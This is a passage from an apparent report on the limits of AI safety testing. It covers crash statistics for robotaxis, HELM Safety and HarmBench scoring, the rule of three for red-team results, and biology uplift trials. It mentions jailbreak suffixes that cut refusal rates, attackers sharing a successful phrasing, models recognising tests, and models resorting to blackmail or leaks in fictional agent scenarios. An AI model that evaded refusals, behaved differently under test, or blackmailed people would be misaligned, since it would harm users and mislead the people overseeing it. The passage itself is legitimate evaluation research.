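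This gives Stanovsky and colleagues a good reply. They accept that cars and drugs still cause unexpected harm, but they say regulators can then correct the theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. The toy's maker could add dangerous requests that don't contain the word "help" and retrain the model, but would not know which shortcut the model might take next. A causal theory seems more useful for repairing a test than for guaranteeing that the first version covers everything.

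IIHS cannot ban a car, but its results reach buyers. Cicchino surveyed Volvo dealers after the S60 did well, and those who gave figures had sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before it, which was slow, and about 16% more than in the week before that.

### What a random sample can show without a theory

The premise about drugs is weaker than the one about cars. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than fifty years without an agreed explanation of how it works. Regulators can accept such a drug because trials assign patients at random, which makes the groups comparable without a causal theory. Doctors had a plausible causal theory for the heart drugs described earlier, but a randomised trial showed that the drugs were killing people. Theory still helps regulators judge which future patients a result applies to, but that is a smaller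 role than Stanovsky and colleagues give it.

Random sampling can support similar predictions for AI. Suppose the toy's maker draws 100,000 requests at random from children's real conversations and checks every answer. If none is dangerous, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 3 divided by the sample size, or 3 in 100,000. The calculation holds however the toy works inside. A toy that detected danger only by the word "help" would fail as soon as the sample included a dangerous request without that word.

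The result may still be uncomfortable. If children make ten million requests a month, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 300 dangerous answers every month.

Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark end up fitting it to the benchmark's quirks, even when the benchmark is hidden. This is a problem when developers reuse a benchmark, but the toy's maker can avoid it by drawing a new sample after it has stopped changing the model.

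Two other conditions are harder to meet. The first is that the toy and the way children use it stay the same. A craze for dares among ten-year-olds, a launch in a new country or a software update would make last month's sample a poor guide to next month. The second is that nobody is searching for failures. A teenager might try two hundred phrasings until the toy explains how to make a bomb, then post the successful one for others to copy. Those requests are not a random sample, so the 3-in-100,000 figure can't be used to estimate how long it would take to find one that works.

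So the conclusion of *Beyond Benchmarks* holds for deliberate misuse and for situations unlike any in the sample, but it is too strong for ordinary accidents in steady use, where regulators can learn a lot by counting them.

### Counting robotaxi crashes

Self-driving cars also rely on deep learning, and nobody has a causal theory that predicts what their software will do at every junction. But people can count their crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) does this for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

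The three IIHS researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, which include many scrapes that no human driver would report to the police. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. The researchers then excluded incidents on private property, those with a human at the wheel and those that were not really crashes. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo cars with no human driver accounted for 64 of these, in 50 million miles of driving.

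The researchers compared that rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers over 222 billion non-freeway miles in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's own published comparison runs to June 2026 and also covers only surface streets.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all police-reportable | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
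| Teoh and colleagues, with injury | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, with injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo, with serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In the first row, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. It found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

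Which human drivers Waymo is compared with matters more than these intervals suggest. For San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo uses only the counties where it operates, gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below the company's human figure and about 47% below the IIHS one.

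Both human groups include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat them without driving as well as a sober, attentive person. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of having none, so the absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's record over that distance is only weak evidence of a lower rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately. For now, injuries and air-bag deployments have to serve as surrogates for deaths.

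Researchers can make these comparisons because driving is a narrow task, crashes are visible, somebody knows the mileage, and human drivers provide a baseline. A crash count can mislead without mileage. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. The IIHS researchers counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in October 2023, but could not tell whether that was a lot because Cruise had not published its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles.

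A general-purpose chatbot has almost none of these advantages. Someone who follows its bad medical advice may never connect the illness with the conversation, and nobody has counted how often friends and search engines give the same people equally bad advice.

### When the cars reached the freeway

Even a good crash record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, but its published comparison excludes those miles. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar mistakes at ramp closures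 and construction zones.

Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so these incidents would not add to a count of crashes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department will reconsider the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo itself relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by tests, before each software release, and does not treat its crash figures as proof that its cars are safe enough.

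## HELM Safety and HarmBench: what an AI safety score measures

HELM Safety is roughly the chatbot equivalent of crash ratings for cars. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched the leaderboard in November 2024. Until then, developers had mostly reported results on safety tests they chose themselves, which made their models hard to compare. HELM Safety runs every model through the same tests and scores it from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest.

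### From thousands of answers to one number

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, describe the five datasets behind the score:

| Dataset | Size at launch | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions | Multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 prompts | Blunt requests for obviously harmful help |
| HarmBench | 321 prompts | Harmful requests, on subjects from harassment to chemical weapons |
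| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 prompts | Attempts by testers to provoke a harmful answer |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | Harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process |

BBQ's questions have correct answers, so a program can mark them. For the other four datasets, two language models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) grade each answer. HELM averages the two grades, then the results within each dataset, and finally the five dataset scores. Each dataset therefore counts for a fifth of the final score, whether it contains 100 prompts or 58,492.

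The choice of judge matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score in the first round, but it made a poor judge because it often refused to grade harmful text. On one batch of especially bad answers, it graded only 73%.

The wording of the prompts affects scores even more. When the Stanford group added computer-generated gibberish that tends to stop models from refusing, Claude 3 Haiku's score on HarmBench fell from 0.91 to 0.63, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.63 to 0.28. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe, and they expected even the highest-scoring models to behave unsafely in some situations.

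### When almost every model passes

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited the June 2026 leaderboard in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using the 81 models with complete results. The average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest. These datasets were saturated, meaning that nearly all models scored near the top and the scores no longer distinguished one model from another.

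Small differences between high scores mean very little. If a model passes 93 of 100 prompts, chance could easily move its score five points in either direction, so a gap between 96% and 91% may only reflect which prompts happened to be in the test. A model that passes all 100 prompts could still have a failure rate of almost 3%, by the same arithmetic as for the talking toy.

A perfect score may reflect a company's filters rather than its model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, but only because their companies' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. These scores are useful for understanding the products, but they don't show how the models would respond without the filters.

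Saturation is common across AI testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Even among those less than two years old, the share was 43%. In 2024, HELM's designers warned of saturation, but a thorough refresh now looks unlikely because the software behind the leaderboard entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

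### One attribute or several?

HarmBench was the exception, with an average pass rate of 0.67. Stewart and colleagues used HarmBench to examine construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the attribute it is said to measure. They called the attribute "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. That is a natural way to read HELM's score, though its designers never promised to measure exactly that.

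The audit covered 398 HarmBench prompts: 199 direct requests, 99 requests placed inside a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model passed a prompt only if both judges gave its answer full marks.

When two models fail different prompts, the prompts may differ in difficulty, or they may test different things. Psychologists separate these explanations with item response theory, which they developed for exams. In its basic form, the theory assumes that:

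chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 2, a model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of passing a prompt of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of passing one of difficulty 2.

If each model has a single ability θ and every a is positive, a model that is more likely than another to pass one prompt is more likely to pass all of them. One θ per model therefore cannot describe a pair in which one model is better at refusing to explain how to make bombs and the other is better at refusing to recite novels. Giving each model several abilities and adding up the a(θ − b) terms for each prompt solves this problem.

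Stewart and colleagues split the data in five different ways. Each time, they fitted both kinds of formula to 80% of the passes and failures and used them to predict the other 20%. They measured the errors by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the actual result. A lower score is better, and predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would score about 0.63.

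| Formula | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical probability given to the true result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, with a minimum pass rate for each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities (direct, scenario, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities (one for each subject) | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 in the top row overstates the case against a single attribute. It probably reflects a poor fit, because an even simpler one-ability formula, which fixes *a* at the same value for every prompt, scored 0.330. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The three-ability formula scored better in all five splits, with fewer adjustable numbers.

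Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Models' abilities on direct and scenario prompts correlated at 0.79, while their copyright ability correlated with these at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reciting a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. When they removed the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). They accept that this does not establish two separate attributes.

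#### Comparing developers

If one attribute explained the results, two models with the same ability would be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever built them. The audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Among models matched on overall ability, the two companies' models still differed on 13 prompts by more than chance would explain. Only one such difference remained when the audit matched models separately on direct, scenario and copyright prompts.

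One company's apparent advantage on those 13 prompts came at least partly from lumping unlike prompts together. But the audit does not show that the companies are equally safe. The researchers estimated ability from the same prompts they were testing, which can hide real differences, and a few differences on cybercrime remained even when they matched models within that subject.

The audit has other limits. Many of the 81 models are closely related, so their results are not independent. Two AI judges gave every mark, and the strict pass rule discards partial credit. HarmBench's original scoring method, which HELM does not use, might give a different pattern. Three abilities also fit the data about as well as seven, so the audit rejects a single attribute but does not establish how many there are.

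*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in their abilities, while three explained 77%. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, were at opposite ends of a factor for strictness of refusal. A developer might therefore improve a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

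### Equal totals, different dangers

Suppose two models each pass 300 of the 398 HarmBench prompts. The prompt counts in this table are real, but the results are invented.

| Subject | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological harm (56 prompts) | 54 | 20 |
| Copyright (100 prompts) | 40 | 74 |
| Everything else (242 prompts) | 206 | 206 |
| Total (398 prompts) | 300 | 300 |

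Models A and B both score 75%, but A fails two of the chemical and biological prompts while B fails 36. Some users, such as novelists, might prefer model B, but almost everyone else would prefer A.

HELM's overall score dilutes this difference further. HarmBench supplies a fifth of the total, and chemical and biological prompts make up 14% of HarmBench. A model that failed all 56 of those prompts would lose less than 3 points out of 100.

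### What most benchmarks leave out

Other safety benchmarks share these problems. Besides the widespread pass-or-fail scoring described earlier, Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, or 81%, test only for risks their designers already knew about. Another 33 test for new versions of familiar problems, for instance by having a program rewrite the prompts. Only two test for dangers nobody had foreseen. About two-thirds of the benchmarks stop after one question and answer, although a real user can keep trying after the first response.

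Their exposure formula, which the first section applied to Claude 3 Haiku, ties a score more closely to real use. It can also be used to set targets that can't be worked out from refusal rates alone. For example, the model gives 69 bad answers to hateful requests per million queries, compared with 11 on self-harm. To bring the 69 down to 11, it would have to refuse 99.2% of hateful requests.

Potential harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in scenarios that involve a suicide attempt. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each failed to give a "good" response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such help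 and does not count injuries.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, on subjects such as reasoning and coding as well as alignment. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers gave "harmlessness" as one example. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

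A test can be flawed without anyone noticing. In one of their examples, some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from exams that ban calculators. Those exams use easy numbers, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers, which are difficult for language models. Similarly, a safety benchmark full of blunt requests could fail to predict how a model will respond to users who ask more subtly.

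### Scores that rise with capability

As described earlier, Arbel worried that a company could raise its safety score just by making its model more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighted to best capture how the models differed. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

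| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33% |
| HarmBench with human-written tricks | Refusing despite attempts to get round the refusal | −31% |
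| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half the benchmarks examined tracked capability closely. The correlation could also depend on the scoring formula. In tests of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one common formula had a 96% correlation with accuracy and another had 20%.

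A benchmark that tracks capability cannot show that safety work succeeded. Suppose a company spends a year on honesty training, and its next model scores 15 points higher on TruthfulQA. The new model is also larger, and larger models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA. To find out what the training achieved, the company would have to compare the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have proposed rules like this before, and that later work often departed from them. The new model may well be more truthful, which is good for its users, but anyone who paid for safety work because of that score might have paid for a larger model that the company would have built anyway.

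Newer studies find a weaker and less stable link. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how likely models are to act unsafely, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) put up to 22 models through four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

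In R-Judge, one of the tests, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. A score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The share of safe records that the model correctly cleared, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of just 0.16 with MMLU. R-Judge's official score has a cruder flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that completed the test.

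The choice of models also affects the result. Wang and colleagues measured how often models resorted to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the data are too limited to be sure that the link weakened.

So Arbel's concern applies to some benchmarks but not others, and a regulator would have to check each one, preferably again with each new generation of models. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also be unrelated to capability. AgentHarm, another of the four tests, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest AgentHarm score of 18 models and was also one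 of the weakest on a graduate-level science exam.

### Ranking models anyway

A score can be useful without measuring a single attribute, like a school average that combines maths and French. Stewart and colleagues accept that a mixed safety score can still rank models well enough for some purposes. Apart from copyright, models' abilities on HarmBench's subjects mostly correlate with each other at about 0.65 to 0.85, so a model near the bottom of the table is probably weak on most of them. The average is therefore a reasonable way to spot bad models, but a poor way to choose between good ones or to enforce a rule about one particular danger.

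Rankings can also become unreliable when the parts of a score conflict. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a composite of nine safety tests with a fresh set of hostile prompts and found almost no relation between the two rankings, with models moving seven places on average. Some of the nine tests reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while others check its output with moderation software. Models that refused nearly everything gave the software little to flag, so they scored only about 42% on one of those tests despite behaving safely. *SSP-Bench* recommends reporting the two kinds of score separately.

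Many of the proposed fixes would take little work. Stewart and colleagues' checks require only the pass-or-fail result for each prompt, which HELM already publishes. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation to capability. Yu and colleagues suggest drawing prompts from real conversations and adding a safety margin, as engineers do, when using a score to estimate real-world risk.

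*AIR-BENCH Live* automatically generates new prompts as governments write new AI risks into their rules. This slows saturation, but a model's score can then change because the test changed. Measuring progress from year to year would require running the old models through the new prompts too.

The people who build benchmarks often have little reason to maintain them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the HarmBench audit, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry evaluated their own products using attacks by testers, records of real use and complaints from users rather than published benchmarks. One developer did not know whether anyone had adopted his benchmark, and another thought companies often published safety benchmarks for public relations.

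They also disagreed about what to do when human raters disagree. A developer working on mental health described repeated training sessions to bring expert raters' judgments closer together, because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Another thought such disagreement was inherent to the subject and that a good benchmark should record the range of views.

All five participants knew that benchmarks go out of date, but only one regularly updated his own. He assumed that any prompt he published would end up in the training data of future models, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. With only five participants, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts and social media, the study cannot represent the field.

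## Red-team tests and uplift trials: what a clean result proves

In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a model cause harm or help someone cause it. They might ask outright for help building a bomb, then hide the request in a story, then try another language. If they get a harmful answer and can reproduce it, they have proved that the model can give it. If they get no harmful answer, the model may be safe, or they may have asked the wrong questions.

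### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of requests, and testers draw n of those requests at random. Each request has a 1 − p chance of a safe answer, so:

chance of a clean result = (1 − p)^n

How high could p be without making a clean result very surprising? By the usual convention, "very surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

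p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the bound for the talking toy. If the true rate were above 3/n, a test of n attempts would come back clean less than one time in twenty.

If 3,000 test prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000. If the model receives a million comparable requests, the test result is consistent with anything from no harmful answers to about 1,000. To lower that maximum to 10, testers would need 300,000 prompts with no harmful answers.

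The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often write many versions of one template. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. If the 3,000 prompts were 25 versions each of 120 templates, and answers within a template had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 880 independent prompts. The maximum would rise from 1,000 harmful answers per million to about 3,400.

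### When attackers choose the prompts

Suppose one odd phrasing gets a harmful answer from the model every time, and appears in 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests. A random sample of 3,000 requests would miss it 97% of the time. The resulting bound of 1,000 harmful answers per million requests would still be correct for ordinary users, who would get about 10. But if someone posts the phrasing online and 5,000 of the next million requests copy it, the model gives 5,000 harmful answers, five times the bound, even though nobody has changed the model.

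A clean result on one set of requests puts no limit on the harm from another set unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, another popular set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Because those questions came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

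Skilled testers can imitate attackers by adapting each message to the last reply, but then the messages no longer count as separate trials. A tester who sends 100 messages this way has run one trial. If thirty testers each do this separately and find nothing, their 3,000 messages count as 30 trials, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10%. This bound covers only the chance that another tester of the same kind would succeed.

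### What a clean result is worth

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. Take a regulator who is unsure whether a model's harm rate is p or half of p. After n clean prompts:

new odds of the higher rate = old odds × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the regulator initially gives the higher rate a 50% probability and that rate is 1 in 100, a clean run lowers the probability to about 7%. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the probability only falls to about 44%. The table shows how many clean prompts it takes to reduce the odds by a given factor.

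| Higher rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the last column. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. Suites of that size can provide strong evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred requests, but almost none about rare catastrophic ones.

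Kaur assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 prompts. If so, no clean result could halve the odds for rates below about 1 in 72,000. Automation could raise that limit, but generating a million prompts is easier than generating a million independent ones, and whoever marks the answers would have to make very few mistakes to find a harm that rare.

A clean red-team test can establish an upper limit on the harm rate for requests drawn in the same way, but not that the model is unable to do the harm or would resist a different kind of request. For harms too rare to test, Kaur wants developers to admit that no feasible benchmark can certify the model and to say what other evidence they are relying on.

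Better testers may help more than extra prompts. Suppose a red team would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would instead succeed against the acceptable model 85% of the time, a clean campaign cuts the odds by only a third. These rates are invented, but developers could estimate the success rate against a dangerous model by trying the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

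Some models can recognise a test, and Kaur notes that this makes a clean result weaker evidence about how they will behave in ordinary use.

### Showing that an ability is absent

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't establish an upper limit on what it can do. Someone may later get better results from the same model with further training or better tools. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain kind in one test, and 71% after other researchers gave it better tools.

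This doesn't contradict Kaur's upper bound, which applies to one way of questioning a model. Barnett and Thiergart are writing about every possible way, including those nobody has invented yet.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse by people. If testers were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, their failure would be real evidence. Testers might gain this advantage by working with a version of the model that has no safety training. The advantage disappears once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a thief steals them. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers in 2024 were well short of this standard.

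Since then, many tests have stopped giving clean results. Companies used to rule out some dangers by pointing to biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, this stopped working in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a model that could answer such questions would make a beginner more dangerous.

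### Uplift trials

Uplift is what a model adds to what a person could already do with ordinary tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes red-team exercises for stopping when harmful text appears and rarely checking what the same person could have managed with a search engine. Uplift trials make that comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model, then measuring how much progress each group makes toward a harmful result or a safe substitute for one.

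The nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that represent steps in making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

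Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The planners had expected success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. By a calculation like the one for lecanemab, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, a sign of a benefit that the main endpoint did not capture. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but their range of 0.74 to 2.62 was also consistent with no effect.

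*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result. The study gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It was smaller and less strictly randomised. It randomly assigned 47 people with science backgrounds, while another ten alternated between working with and without models.

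Several of the same models were available in both studies, so much of the difference in results is probably due to what each study measured. A model can often answer a written question by itself, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models working alone often beat the people using them. In a laboratory, a person still has to recognise bad advice and do the work by hand. The computer study alone would have given much more cause for worry.

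In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a group led by Amazon researchers, chose an outcome between these two. They asked non-experts to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some plans written with the model's help contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over ordinary internet research only for radiological weapons. Without the comparison group, they could easily have blamed the model for plans that people could have written anyway.

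### Almost a clinical trial

Of all AI safety tests, the uplift trial most resembles a drug trial. The Active Site researchers assigned people at random, fixed the endpoint in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used a model. The participants knew whether they had used one, because there is no placebo for a chatbot.

Other differences are harder to manage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine and other fields, and warns that people in the control group may secretly use AI and that companies may update a model partway through a trial. Both happened to some extent in the Active Site trial. Four people in the internet-only group admitted using AI occasionally, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions, and two new models became available before the trial ended. The guidelines also point out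 that AI organisations define uplift in conflicting ways.

Researchers also disagree about how much evidence to demand. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% before researchers announce a new effect, ten times stricter than the usual 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the 5% and worry more about missing a real danger, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters. Their position seems better for a trial used to decide whether to release a model. A drug company has to prove that its product has an effect, so an inconclusive trial counts against it. An AI company would like its trial to find no uplift, and a small, badly run trial is quite likely to miss uplift that exists.

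Vaccaro and colleagues propose setting a limit on uplift in advance and claiming safety only if the data rule out anything above it. They mention fivefold as a possible limit. The Active Site result would pass that test, because the upper end of its confidence interval is 2.62, but it would fail if the limit were twofold. The trial is therefore evidence against fivefold uplift, but it doesn't prove the models harmless.

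#### Why the outcome is still a surrogate

Even a perfect uplift trial measures only a step towards harm, because nobody can ethically run a trial that measures the harm itself. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and recruited volunteers who did not have to evade the police.

So the link from uplift to harm rests on judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and people with good forecasting records, and the median estimate was 0.3%. After the forecasters had seen the Active Site result, the researchers asked them to imagine that a repeat with newer models found success rates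 of 25% with models and 5% without. Under that assumption, the median rose to 0.7%.

Fivefold uplift therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk, which is the closest anyone has come to converting this surrogate into an estimate of harm. The conversion is shaky, because the same forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models to succeed in the original trial, and the virologists had expected 40%. For lecanemab, a later trial could check whether the reduction in amyloid went with a benefit to patients, but the only check here would be to count outbreaks, which are too rare for that.

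The results also go out of date quickly. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says four frontier models came out while it was running. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the 2025 models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

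METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies run on every model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running new trials when the prediction looks worrying. Both plans depend on the benchmarks being good surrogates for the trials.

### Testing the test

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, offers a method for checking this kind of surrogate. It is designed for companies deciding whether to release a change to an AI product after an offline test or to run a randomised trial on live users first:

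1. The company starts with a log of similar past changes, as described earlier, with each one's effect on the test score and on users in a live trial.
2. It removes the random error from both measurements, because noisy data can hide a real relationship. In Schultzberg's invented example, a customer-service chatbot, the test effects explain 60% of the variation in the true live effects, but the raw data would show only 24%.
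3. It uses the corrected relationship to estimate, from a new change's test score, the chance that the change will fail to help users.
4. It releases the change if that chance is 10% or less, drops it if the chance of helping is 10% or less, and runs a live trial if neither is true.

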